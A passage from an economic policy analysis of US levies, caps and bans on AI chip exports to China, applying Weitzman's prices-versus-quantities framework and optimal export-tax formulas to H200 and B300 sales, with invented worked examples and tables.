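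Black-market prices show what some buyers will pay. While Chinese customs officials were holding H200s at the border, resellers valued eight-chip H200 servers at 50 per cent above the official Chinese list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. On a $27,000 chip, that premium is about $13,500, twice the amount of a 25 per cent levy.

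Premiums on the banned Blackwell chips have grown much larger. In April, The Next Web (2026) cited Reuters sources who said that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sold in China for about 7 million yuan ($1 million), against a US list price of around $550,000. The Chinese price had been roughly 4 million yuan in late 2025, close to the US price, but it rose as a crackdown on smuggling cut supply. By late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Servers with the A100, a chip from 2020, also rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, as Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China* reported. Chinese buyers were evidently short of computing power in general, not just of the newest chips.

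These prices are weak evidence about the average buyer. Few smuggled chips are for sale, so the buyers are those who need them most, and the price also has to compensate smugglers for their risk. The $3.4 million is an asking price at the top of the range. In the same week, Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s had come up for sale after the American move against remote access. That extra supply should lower prices, so few buyers may be paying the highest ones.

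### Inferring elasticity from margins

There seems to be no published estimate of how strongly Chinese demand for AI chips responds to price, but Nvidia's profit margin allows an indirect one. Under Lerner's rule, when a seller with market power sets its most profitable price, its margin as a fraction of that price equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8 per cent implies an elasticity of about 1.3, so a 1 per cent price rise would reduce its sales by about 1.3 per cent.

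That number is rough because the margin covers all of Nvidia's products and customers, and because it measures accounting costs, which understate the cost of exporting a chip when capacity is scarce. The long queue for H200s also suggests that Nvidia was charging less than the most profitable price. If so, demand at $27,000 was less elastic than the rule implies.

Black-market prices suggest that a demand curve with a long upper tail fits this market better than a straight line. If demand were a straight line, no buyer would pay more than A = 2P − c, where P is the price the seller would choose without a levy. That limit can never be more than twice P, and with a 75 per cent margin it is 1.75 times P. In April, Chinese buyers were already paying about 1.8 times the American price for B300 servers, and by November sellers were asking five or six times that price. Demand may have grown during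 the year, and Nvidia might charge Chinese customers more than American ones if it could sell to them freely. Even so, some companies will pay several times the normal price, which a straight line seems to describe poorly. A levy reduces sales more on a curve with a long upper tail because the seller passes more of it on.

### The rate that would halve sales

With straight-line demand, sales halve when the levy raises the seller's effective cost, c/(1 − r), to the price it charged before the levy. Setting c/(1 − r) = P and solving for the rate gives

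r = (P − c)/P,

which is the seller's original margin. In the invented market this is 82 per cent when chips are plentiful and 33 per cent when they are scarce.

If demand instead has constant elasticity e, the seller raises its price in proportion to its effective cost, and sales fall to (1 − r)^e of their former level. Because e is 1 divided by the margin m, a levy rate of 1 − 0.5^m halves sales. The next table uses Nvidia's reported margin for plentiful chips and the one-third margin from the example for scarce ones.

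| Supply and the seller's margin | Shape of demand | Fall in sales from a 25% levy | Rate that halves sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, 75% margin | straight line | 6% | 75% |
| Plentiful, 75% margin | constant elasticity | 32% | 40% |
| Scarce, 33% margin | straight line | 33% | 33% |
| Scarce, 33% margin | constant elasticity | 58% | 21% |

The levy needed to halve sales is therefore between about 20 and 75 per cent of the buyer's price. The black-market evidence supports the constant-elasticity rows. In those rows, a levy of around 40 per cent would halve sales even if chips were plentiful, and the 50 per cent that Trump first asked for would cut them by more than half. The 25 per cent rate would halve sales only if chips were scarce.

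Competition from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could lower the halving rate, because buyers with a good alternative are more sensitive to price. Shortages raise it, because a seller with more orders than chips can lose many customers before its sales fall. All of these rates assume a levy on the full price the buyer pays, but the American charge may not have applied to the full price.

### What the levy is charged on

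A levy's effect also depends on its base, the value or quantity that officials apply it to. Here are four bases in the invented market, where a chip costs $6,000 to make.

| Base and rate | Charge per chip, plentiful | Fall in exports | Charge per chip, scarce | Fall in exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the price the buyer pays | $8,500 | 4% | $12,500 | 33% |
| 25% of the price before the levy | $6,750 | 3% | $9,750 | 25% |
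| 25% of manufacturing cost | $1,500 | 3% | $1,500 | 5% |
| Fixed sum per chip | $8,500 | 16% | $8,500 | 28% |

When chips are plentiful, a $1,500 levy on manufacturing cost reduces exports as much as a $6,750 levy on the sale price because, like a fixed sum, it cannot be reduced by lowering the price. When chips are scarce, a levy on manufacturing cost is much too small to matter. To halve exports, the government would need to charge 450 per cent of manufacturing cost when chips are plentiful and 250 per cent when they are scarce.

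**Sale price.** Nvidia could reduce a levy on the sale price by shifting part of a chip's price to other things it sells. If it charged $15,000 for a chip and $12,000 for the software and support that come with it, a 25 per cent levy on the chip alone would bring in $3,750 instead of $6,750. It could also charge a customer a little more for untaxed products, such as gaming chips, and less for H200s. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, noted in its analysis of the 15 per cent deal of 2025 that, without safeguards, a chipmaker could sell to a middleman who then resells to China. If the levy applied to the first sale, the middleman's mark-up would go untaxed. Officials could tax the whole bundle or set a minimum taxable value for each model, though they would have to keep that value up to date.

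The tariff on H200s is charged on their **customs value**, which gives an exporter a reason to import the chip into the United States at the lowest price it can defend. For instance, one subsidiary could buy from the manufacturer and import at cost while another sells to the Chinese customer. If the exporter imports a bare module for testing and builds it into a server abroad, the duty doesn't cover anything added after the test. Customs authorities have long policed prices between related companies, but usually to protect revenue, and a value that satisfies them may still be far below the Chinese sale price.

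A levy could be a fixed charge per chip. Officials can count chips more easily than they can check invoices, and discounts do not affect the count. But a fixed charge adds proportionally less to the price of more powerful, expensive chips. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* gave an early price range of $12,000 to $15,000 for the H20. A levy of $5,000 would raise that price by 33 to 42 per cent, but would raise the price of a $27,000 H200 by only 19 per cent. Buyers would shift towards the more powerful H200, which would work against the policy's security purpose. Chipmakers would also have a reason to put more computing power into each unit. Blackwell already joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, and a rule that counts packages would charge for them once.

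A levy per unit of processing power tracks what governments are worried about more closely than any price does. Wccftech's *NVIDIA plans to make H200 AI chip an appealing option* cited Chinese reports that an eight-chip H200 cluster would cost around $200,000, about the same as a comparable H20 system, for more than six times the performance. A 25 per cent levy on the sale price would collect about $50,000 on either system, so the H200's levy per unit of computing would be less than a sixth of the H20's. A performance levy would charge the H200 system more than six times as much as the H20 system, and Nvidia could not reduce the levy by discounting the chips.

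Nvidia could still design chips to reduce the levy, much as it designed the A800 and H800 to fall outside the 2022 export rules. The later H20 combined low arithmetic speed, which the rules counted, with fast memory, which they didn't count but which is very useful for running trained models. A levy based only on arithmetic speed would encourage more chips like the H20. A seller might also use software to slow a chip during the test and remove the limit after delivery. The independent laboratory that must already test H200s before export could check for this and measure memory speed as well, but officials would then have to decide how much to charge for arithmetic speed and how much for memory speed.

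## Fixing the price or fixing the quantity when demand is uncertain

The previous section's estimates of how far a 25 per cent levy would cut sales ranged from 6 to 58 per cent. A cap avoids that uncertainty, but it doesn't adjust when demand is much higher or lower than officials expected. Weitzman's 1974 paper gives a rule for choosing between the two. A levy does better when the harm from each extra chip rises slowly as exports grow, and a cap does better when it rises steeply. The limited evidence on older chips such as the H200 suggests that the harm rises slowly, which favours a levy. A cap would do better if Chinese demand tended to surge just as the chips became more dangerous.

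### Weitzman's rule for exports

Let q be the number of chips exported in a year. The private gain from one more chip is what its buyer would pay minus what it costs to supply:

marginal private gain = a + u − bq.

Here a is the gain on the first chip in an average year, and b is the rate at which the gain falls as exports grow, because the keenest buyers come first. The term u is a shift in demand that officials cannot foresee. It averages zero and has variance s². The security damage from one more chip is

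marginal harm = h + dq,

where h is the harm from the first chip and d is the rate at which harm rises. The model assumes that many sellers compete, that officials count the gains of buyers as well as sellers, and that officials must choose the levy or cap before they learn u.

The best cap sets the average marginal gain equal to the marginal harm. That gives a quantity Q = (a − h)/(b + d).

Under a levy of t per chip, buyers and sellers trade until the private gain from the next chip falls to t, so exports are (a + u − t)/b. The best levy equals the marginal harm at Q, which is h + dQ. Exports then average Q, as under the cap, but in a given year they are Q + u/b.

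The two instruments therefore differ only by the swing u/b. Moving exports away from Q by an amount x changes the net benefit by

ux − (b + d)x²/2.

The first term is the value of sending more chips when buyers want them more, and the second is the cost of straying from Q. Putting x = u/b and averaging over all possible values of u gives

expected advantage of the levy = s²(b − d)/(2b²).

A levy is better when d is smaller than b, and a cap is better when d is larger. Weitzman's formula is about a good that society wants more of, such as clean air. It becomes the formula used here if the good is chips withheld from export, because withholding them deprives buyers and sellers of their private gain but spares the public the harm.

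Weitzman found that uncertainty about h hurts both instruments equally, as long as it is unrelated to the shifts in demand, so it does not appear in the result. If officials have little idea how dangerous the chips are, that is not by itself a reason to prefer a cap.

### A worked example

In this invented example, q is in hundreds of thousands of chips, values are in thousands of dollars per chip, and a = 50, b = 4 and h = 10. The keenest buyer values a chip at $50,000 more than it costs to supply, each further 100,000 chips sold lowers that margin by $4,000 for the next buyer, and the first chip does $10,000 of harm. Demand is equally likely to be $10,000 per chip stronger or weaker than average, so s = 10.

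If each additional 100,000 chips raises the harm per chip by $1,000, d = 1 and the formula gives 100 × 3/32, or about 9.4 units. One unit is $100 million (100,000 chips times $1,000), so the levy is better by about $0.94 billion a year. If the harm per chip rises by $8,000 instead, the cap is better by $1.25 billion a year.

| | Harm rises slowly (d = 1) | Harm rises steeply (d = 8) |
|---|---|---|
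| Best cap | 800,000 chips | 333,000 chips |
| Best levy | $18,000 per chip | $36,700 per chip |
| Weak demand: exports under the levy | 550,000 | 83,000 |
| Weak demand: ideal exports | 600,000 | 250,000 |
| Strong demand: exports under the levy | 1,050,000 | 583,000 |
| Strong demand: ideal exports | 1,000,000 | 417,000 |
| Average loss from the levy's errors | $0.06 billion | $1.67 billion |
| Average loss from the cap's errors | $1.00 billion | $0.42 billion |

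Under the levy, exports rise or fall with demand by 250,000 chips in both columns. This is almost exactly the right response if harm rises slowly. When harm rises steeply, exports are seven times as high in a year of strong demand as in a year of weak demand, although the ideal number changes by much less.

Misjudging the harm costs far more than picking the wrong instrument. If officials believe d is 1 when it is 8, they set a cap of 800,000 instead of the correct 333,000 and lose $13.1 billion a year.

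### Market power and uncertain responses

These results depend heavily on the assumption that sellers compete. A single seller that sees strong demand raises its price as well as its sales, so its exports swing only half as far, by 125,000 chips in the example. The levy's expected advantage becomes s²(3b − d)/(8b²), which is positive when harm rises less than three times as fast as the private gain falls. In the steep case, a levy of about $23,300 does better than the cap by $0.31 billion. In the gentle case, the seller would export only 625,000 chips without a levy, fewer than the ideal 800,000, so officials would have no reason to charge one. Nvidia's market power therefore strengthens the case for a levy over a cap when harm rises steeply, and weakens the case for any restriction when harm rises slowly.

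Uncertainty about b, by contrast, favours fixing the quantity, as Weitzman showed in a footnote. The formula treats b as known, but nobody has measured how strongly Chinese buyers respond to price. With competing sellers, a levy is better only if d(1 + v) is less than b, where v is the variance of the response to price divided by the square of its average. If the standard deviation is as large as the average response, v = 1, and harm must rise less than half as fast as the private gain falls for the levy to be better. In the gentle case the levy would still be better, but by $0.63 billion instead of $0.94 billion.

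Weitzman also noticed that setting a price can go disastrously wrong more easily than setting a quantity. Suppose most buyers value a chip at nearly the same amount, which makes b very small. A levy slightly below that amount then allows a very large number of exports, and one slightly above it stops nearly all of them. If b is very large, exports hardly respond to anything, and the choice of instrument makes little difference.

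None of this would matter if officials could adjust the levy continuously, but the H200 trade changed faster than policy. While the tariff stayed at 25 per cent, Nvidia's licensed sales to China more than doubled from one quarter to the next and then, as Reuters reported, stopped. Officials who set a levy have no more control over Beijing's import permits than over demand.

### When a ban is best

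Weitzman assumed that the best quantity lies between zero and the unrestricted amount. A ban is right when that assumption fails because even the first chip does more harm than the most any buyer would pay above the cost of supplying it. In the example, h would have to exceed $50,000 for a ban to be the best cap, and $60,000 for a ban to be right even in a year of strong demand.

Between those two figures, a very high levy does slightly better than a ban. For example, if h is $52,000 and d = 1, a levy of $53,600 stops all exports in a weak year but allows 160,000 chips to be exported in a strong year, when buyers value them at more than the harm they do. The average gain over a ban is $0.32 billion a year.

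The condition for a ban is the same even if Chinese buyers' gains are not counted, as an American official may argue they should not be. When only a few chips are for sale, buyers pay nearly as much as the chips are worth to them, and that money goes to the seller or the American government.

Black-market buyers who paid about $1 million for an eight-chip B300 server in April 2026 were paying roughly $56,000 per chip above the American list price. By this test, a complete ban on B300s is right only if even the first few exported chips would each do at least around that much harm.

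That may be a low bar if the fear is misuse by a small group. Fifty chips could be enough to run a dangerous model, and at $56,000 each, the bar for all fifty is $2.8 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance that they lead to an attack causing $3 billion in harm is an expected harm of $3 million, which exceeds that bar. But China already has many such chips, and only the harm that the extra chips make possible should count. A group that could already obtain fifty chips there would gain little from fifty more.

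### How harm changes with the number of chips

The choice between a levy and a cap depends on d, which nobody has measured. Different uses of chips suggest different values.

The simplest case is running trained models, where twice as many chips can serve twice as many users or analyse twice as much surveillance footage. Each chip therefore adds about the same harm as the last, so d is close to zero and a levy suits this case well.

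Models tend to improve by roughly equal steps each time the computing power used to train them doubles. If harm follows capability, going from 100,000 chips to 200,000 does as much harm as going from one million to two million, so the average chip in the second step does a tenth as much. Harm per chip then falls as exports grow, which makes d negative and favours a levy even more strongly. But if harm per chip falls faster than the private gain per chip, the early chips do most of the damage and the later ones bring mainly benefits, so a government should either ban exports or leave them unrestricted.

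Harm could instead jump once exports pass a threshold. The largest AI models now use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and a country with fewer might be unable to train a competitive one. Weitzman's example of such a jump was military, "the level of defence which just neutralizes an opponent's offence". Suppose that harm rises by $10 billion once exports pass 800,000 chips. In the worked example, a cap of 800,000 would prevent this every year, while a levy that produced average exports of 800,000 would let exports pass the threshold in half of all years. To prevent that even when demand was strong, officials would have to raise the levy from $18,000 to $28,000, which would reduce average exports to 550,000.

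But to set the right cap, officials would have to know where the threshold is. If it could lie anywhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million chips with equal probability, each extra chip in that range has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the $10 billion loss. The expected harm is then a constant $10,000 per chip across the range, which makes a levy the better choice.

The threshold for frontier training, if there is one, is uncertain and rising. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. A developer that needed 100,000 H200s one year would need about 420,000 the next, if the run took as long and used the chips equally well. A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to what one developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds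 that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading laboratories. China could cross a training threshold without importing any chips, by concentrating those it already has in one company.

A slower process could make harm rise with quantity. The Carnegie Endowment argues that a national lead in computing power compounds, because more chips lead to better products, more revenue and more research. OpenAI used most of its computing power for research in 2024, so extra chips would speed up the development of later models as well as the current one. This is a plausible reason to expect a positive d, but the effect would build up over years, and one year's swing of 250,000 chips would change it only slightly.

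Analysts also disagree about how much harm an older chip can do. Two Washington think tanks took different views in 2025. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* argues that selling H200s would not squander the American lead because Nvidia had already moved on to Blackwell. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* estimated that a Chinese laboratory could make up for the H200's weaker performance by using more chips, matching an American training cluster for about 50 per cent more money. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

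The Institute for Progress had the stronger argument when it published, but ITIF's has grown stronger since. Developers have typically used chips for frontier training for about four years, and the first Hoppers date from 2022. The 50 per cent figure also assumes that developers train with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can work much faster with 4-bit numbers, which Hoppers cannot process directly. If American laboratories learn to train with 4-bit numbers, H200 clusters will deliver only a fifth as much training performance per dollar as the best Blackwell clusters.

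### Estimates of the American lead

Estimates of national computing power show how much difference a given number of exports would make. The most prominent come from the Institute for Progress, which estimated that the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips produced in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. The upper figure applies if American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic.

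If the United States allowed unlimited H200 sales, the ratio would fall to between 2.1 and 6.7 with 4-bit arithmetic, and to between 1.3 and 4.0 without it. The report's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 rather than 1.3. These scenarios assume that China could buy a quarter to nearly half of the chips that Nvidia, or the whole American industry, planned to make, but would get less computing power for its money because H200s are less efficient. They also assume up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies. No sales on that scale took place in 2026.

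The 21-to-49 range adjusts an earlier figure of 31 from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which is easy to reconstruct:

1. American chip companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026. This assumes that the world's stock of Nvidia AI chips grows 2.3-fold during the year.
2. American customers would get three-quarters of that output, or 5.17 million.
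3. China would make the equivalent of 167,000 B300s. This is the average of two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, plus half as much again for other Chinese companies.
4. Dividing 5.17 million by 167,000 gives 31.

Using only the lower Huawei forecast would give a ratio of 56, and using only the higher one would give 22. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 estimate that Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, which is consistent with either forecast.

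Smuggling matters even more. The Institute for Progress assumed that smugglers might take 4 per cent of American output to China, based on an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. That alone cuts the ratio from 31 to about 12. If legal H200 exports do not reduce American supply, adding them to the same assumptions gives the following ratios.

| H200s exported to China in 2026 | US-China ratio, no smuggling | US-China ratio, with smuggling |
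|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 11.7 |
| 110,000 (roughly the most that Nvidia sold by late October) | 26 | 10.9 |
| 890,000 (CNAS's estimate of the American cap) | 13 | 7.6 |
| 2 million (Chinese companies' early orders) | 7.4 | 5.3 |

With smuggling included, the H200s that Nvidia actually sold barely changed the ratio. Filling the cap would have cut it by about a third.

The table also shows why a ratio is a tricky measure of harm. Without smuggling, the first 890,000 chips reduce the ratio by 18 points and the next 1.1 million reduce it by fewer than 6, so exports seem to do most of their harm early. Over the same range, China's share of the two countries' combined new computing power rises much more steadily, from 3 to 7 to 12 per cent. Measuring harm by the ratio therefore makes d negative, while measuring it by the share puts d near zero. Neither measure gives the large positive d that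 would favour a cap.

All these ratios describe one year's production. China has a larger share of the total stock of chips, since it bought many before the controls tightened. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset in March 2025 and China 15 per cent, a ratio of 5 to 1. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) put the ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about 7 to 1. These sources count different sets of chips, so the differences between them do not show a trend.

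Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, credits the export controls with raising the American share from 51 to 74 per cent since October 2022 and cutting China's from 33 to 14 per cent. The controls probably explain much of the Chinese decline, but American companies were also spending heavily on data centres, which would have raised the American share anyway.

Smuggled chips are the largest gap in these counts. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's total could therefore have been between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so selling every H200 allowed under the American cap would have added roughly 45 per cent to the central estimate of China's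 total, 2 million. The H200s that Nvidia sold by late October added at most 5 or 6 per cent.

This uncertainty affects caps as well as levies. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing exports only while the United States has at least ten times as much AI data-centre computing power as China. Under the Institute for Progress's assumptions, applying this rule to 2026 production would allow exports of about 1.3 million H200s if there were no smuggling, but only 280,000 at the institute's assumed smuggling rate. A cap fixes the number of legal exports, but officials would still not know the resulting ratio of American to Chinese computing power.

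Even when a rule's formula is published, estimates of how many chips it allows can differ. CNAS calculated that the January rule allowed the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated up to one million, and AI Frontiers estimated that it could allow as many as two million.

### When demand and danger rise together

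The basic rule assumes that shifts in demand have nothing to do with shifts in danger. Weitzman dealt with the alternative in another footnote, and the economist Robert Stavins built a 1996 paper on it. Let c be the covariance between the unexpected change in demand and the unexpected change in harm per chip, which is positive if they tend to rise together. With competing sellers, the levy's expected advantage becomes

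s²(b − d)/(2b²) − c/b.

In the gentle version of the worked example, suppose each chip does $4,000 more harm than average in years of strong demand and $4,000 less in years of weak demand. Then c = 10 × 4 = 40, and the last term subtracts $1 billion from the levy's $0.94 billion advantage. The cap is better whenever the swing in harm exceeds $3,750 per chip.

Advances in AI could easily cause such a link. A new training method that produces a more useful model from the same chips will raise demand for chips, and it may also make the model better at finding weaknesses in computer systems. A government preparing for a conflict might also stockpile chips just when its rivals most want to keep chips from it. In either case, exports under a levy would surge when they are more dangerous.

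Trouble at Chinese chipmakers would have the opposite effect. If Huawei had a bad year, Chinese companies would want more H200s, but China would have less computing power overall. If harm per chip rises with China's total computing power, each imported chip would then do less harm than usual. The two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output differ by the equivalent of about 370,000 H200s, so this effect could be substantial.

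Epoch AI expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that limits Huawei to ease. It estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Swings in Chinese demand may then come less from memory shortages and more from AI progress and politics. This shift would weaken the case for a levy.

### Chips that accumulate and age

An exported chip does harm for as long as someone uses it, and the exporting government cannot recall it. Economists have studied the same problem with greenhouse gases, which stay in the air for many years. Michael Hoel and Larry Karp in 2002, and Richard Newell and William Pizer in 2003, extended Weitzman's comparison to harm that depends on how much has accumulated. Both pairs favoured taxes over quotas for greenhouse gases.

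For chips, suppose that harm depends on the total number in China, and that each chip loses a fraction k of its importance every year as better ones appear. An unexpected 100,000 exports this year then count as 100,000 × (1 − k) next year, and so on. The damage from an error grows with its square. If officials do nothing to correct it and give each future year's harm 95 per cent of the weight of the year before, the steepness of harm in Weitzman's rule becomes

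d/(1 − 0.95(1 − k)²).

The next table shows how steeply harm can rise before a levy stops being the better choice. It assumes b = 4 as before, competing sellers, and a new demand shock each year.

| How quickly an exported chip loses importance | Multiplier on d | Largest d that favours a levy |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely within a year | 1 | 4.0 |
| 60% a year | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Half every two years | 1.9 | 2.1 |
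| Never | 20 | 0.2 |

A cap would be better in almost every case if chips never aged, but they age quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a given chip's weight relative to new supply falls by 60 per cent a year. Chips have typically spent four years in frontier training, which suggests slower ageing, perhaps closer to the third row. At either rate, a levy is still better in the gentle version of the example, where d = 1.

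The comparison with greenhouse gases makes the levy look somewhat better than it is. One year's emissions add very little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so even a large error hardly changes the harm from the next tonne. But a swing of 250,000 H200s would equal about an eighth of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Demand shocks may also last for several years, and the errors would then accumulate in the same direction.

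An accumulating stock of chips also makes a flexible cap more attractive. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis to tradable permits, suggests that when a pollutant accumulates, firms should be allowed to save unused permits for later. If the total number of chips in China is what matters, it makes little difference whether 100,000 H200s arrive this year or next. A chipmaker that sold fewer than its cap allowed could carry the rest forward. Exports could then follow demand, as they do under a levy, but the total over several years would still be limited. Officials would have to define the saved allowance in H200s or in units of computing performance. Otherwise a chipmaker could save permits for old chips and use them for much more powerful ones.

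The effects of a wrongly set cap last as long as those of a demand swing under a levy. AI Frontiers notes that public estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips to about 800,000, and that chips sold because of a wrong estimate stay in use for years after officials correct it. Under either instrument, officials can offset an excess by allowing fewer exports later. In the steep version of the worked example, a strong year under the levy sends 250,000 more chips than officials planned. If chips lose half their importance every two years, that excess still counts as about 177,000 chips the next year, and officials could offset it by cutting planned exports from 333,000 to 156,000. After several strong years in a row, even stopping exports completely might not offset the excess.

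## The best rate for a levy and the effect on rival chipmakers

The comparison of levies and caps in the previous section included Chinese buyers' gains, but an American government may care only about American income and security. For that government, the best levy per chip on a dominant chipmaker roughly equals the harm done by exporting one more chip. The levy should be lower if Chinese chipmakers would replace many of the chips it keeps out. They could replace few in 2026, but their output is growing.

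### The classical optimal export tax

A country that supplies much of the world's chips can gain from an export tax even if the chips do no harm. Competing sellers each take the price as given, so none limits its sales to keep the price up. A tax makes them all export less, so foreign buyers pay more for each chip.

To find the best rate, let P be the price foreign buyers pay when the country exports Q chips, and let c be the cost of supplying each one. The country earns (P − c) × Q, counting profits and tax revenue together. One more chip brings in P but lowers the price of all the others by a small amount, d. The country should therefore export until

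P − dQ = c.

Competing sellers who pay a levy of t per chip export until P − t = c. They stop at the right point if t = dQ, and dividing by P gives

t/P = 1/ε,

where ε is the elasticity of foreign demand. If a 1 per cent price rise cuts sales by 2 per cent, the best levy is half the foreign price. If it cuts sales by 5 per cent, the best levy is a fifth.

In the first section's invented market, where competing sellers supply chips at $20,000 each, this rule gives a levy of $15,000 per chip, or 43 per cent of the buyer's price. The exporting country gains $4.5 billion, the most any levy could raise there. Foreign buyers lose $6.75 billion, so the world is $2.25 billion worse off. The textbook *International Trade Theory and Policy* gives the general result that a small export tax makes a large exporting country better off, but too high a tax makes it worse off.

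Governments seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Market Power and Export Taxes* found that countries tend to set higher export taxes where foreign demand is less elastic. How much a country can gain this way is less clear. *Should We Tax Trade?* (Costinot and Werning, 2026) cites two models of the equivalent tax on imports, with median best rates of about 60 and 160 per cent. Yet when the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods, the prices foreign sellers received barely fell. Costinot and Werning add that this evidence does not show how far the United States could raise the prices of its own exports.

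### What is left to tax when one seller dominates

As a single seller, Nvidia already considers how each sale affects its price, so it would choose the price that maximises the country's income even without a levy. In the invented market, that price is $35,000. A levy meant to raise it further would reduce the country's income.

The economist Dani Rodrik studied the cases between these extremes in 1989. When a country has several large exporters, each considers how its sales lower the price of its own chips but ignores the loss to the others. The best levy on each seller is (1 − s)/ε, where s is its share of the country's exports. Nvidia accounted for about two-thirds of the chips BIS had approved for China by May 2026, and AMD for the rest. If their chips were interchangeable and the elasticity, ε, were 2, the best levy would be 17 per cent for Nvidia and 33 per cent for AMD. The United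 States charged both companies 25 per cent.

Even a dominant chipmaker does not bear the security harm from its exports. Suppose that each exported chip in the invented market does $15,000 of harm. The country should then export 150,000 chips at $42,500 each. Competing sellers would export that number under a levy of $22,500 per chip, with $15,000 for the harm and $7,500 for the effect on price. A single seller would need a levy of only $15,000. The best fixed levy per chip on a dominant seller therefore equals the marginal harm.

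With a percentage levy, the best rate also depends on what the seller gives up by exporting a chip. If that cost is c and the marginal harm is H, the best rate is

r = H/(c + H).

This formula can also be used in reverse to find how much harm would justify a given rate. The table uses the costs from the earlier section on who pays a levy: $6,000 to make a chip when chips are plentiful, and $30,000 for a lost American sale when they are scarce.

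| Levy as a share of the buyer's price | Harm per chip that justifies it, plentiful | Harm per chip that justifies it, scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,100 | $5,300 |
| 25% | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $6,000 | $30,000 |

An official who estimated the harm at $15,000 per chip should have asked for a levy of 33 per cent when chips were scarce and 71 per cent when they were plentiful. The rate Trump agreed with Nvidia was too low in both cases. If customs officials charged the tariff on manufacturing cost, it came to $1,500 per chip, which would be right only if each chip did $1,500 of harm.

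Nvidia may not have taken the whole gain, since the long queue for H200s suggests it could have charged more. In that case, a levy could still have taken some money from Chinese buyers. A government might also want a levy simply because it would rather have the money than leave it with Nvidia's shareholders, some of whom are foreign.

### Charging for harm that happens abroad

Costinot and Werning treat trade taxes like taxes on pollution. Suppose a government allows one fewer chip to be exported. It loses the levy on that chip but avoids the harm the chip would have done. At the best rate the two amounts are equal, so

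t = H × (Δe/Δx).

Here e is the amount of some harmful activity, such as a foreign army's use of AI, and H is the harm from one more unit of it. The ratio Δe/Δx is the increase in that activity caused by one more exported chip. Costinot and Werning write the formula for imports, but it applies equally to export taxes. They apply it to geopolitics as well as pollution. A country worried about another's military actions should restrict trade in each good in proportion to that good's influence on those actions.

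Much of the dispute over chip exports is about the ratio Δe/Δx. Suppose a chip's worth of extra computing power in China does $15,000 of harm. If Chinese firms make four more chips for every ten the United States withholds, the ratio is 0.6 and the best levy is $9,000. If they replace all ten, the best levy is zero. If withholding chips eventually left China with more computing power, the ratio would be negative and the United States should subsidise its exports.

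Costinot and Werning also warn that taxing trade to fix a domestic problem is "acupuncture with a fork", because a more precise tool usually exists. They make an exception for harm that originates abroad, since a government cannot directly tax what foreigners do. That exception applies only partly to chips. The United States cannot tax Chinese weapons research, but it can refuse licences to the laboratories that do it, which is more precise than charging every buyer the same rate.

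Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, work out a formula for goods with both military and civilian uses. In a simple version with no other trade taxes, the best levy as a share of the buyer's price is

r = (1 + k)/ε.

The 1 is the classical gain from a higher price, and k is the security term. k equals the share of sales that ends up with the foreign military, multiplied by the ratio of home to foreign defence spending, minus the share that returns home inside imported products. The spending ratio reflects how much the exporting country values military strength, and the subtraction accounts for the levy making those imports more expensive too. For illustration, Alekseev and Lin assume that 20 per cent of American chip sales to China end up with the Chinese military and 10 per cent return to America in electronics.

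If the United States spends three times as much on defence as China, k is 3 × 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.5. With an elasticity of 2, the best levy on competing sellers is 75 per cent. A dominant seller has already raised the price, so the levy that brings the price to the same level is k/(ε − 1), or 50 per cent. If Chinese buyers could switch more easily to their own chips and the elasticity rose to 4, the levy on a dominant seller would fall to 17 per cent.

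With the elasticity of 1.3 inferred earlier from Nvidia's profit margin, the formula gives a rate above 100 per cent, which amounts to a ban. But if only 2 per cent of sales reached the Chinese military, k would be slightly negative and there would be no reason to impose a levy on a dominant seller. The best rate therefore depends mostly on the military share of sales, which nobody outside China can observe well. Alekseev and Lin estimate that industrial policy, such as subsidies for domestic production, affects the military balance about five times as much as trade policy does, because countries make most of their own military equipment.

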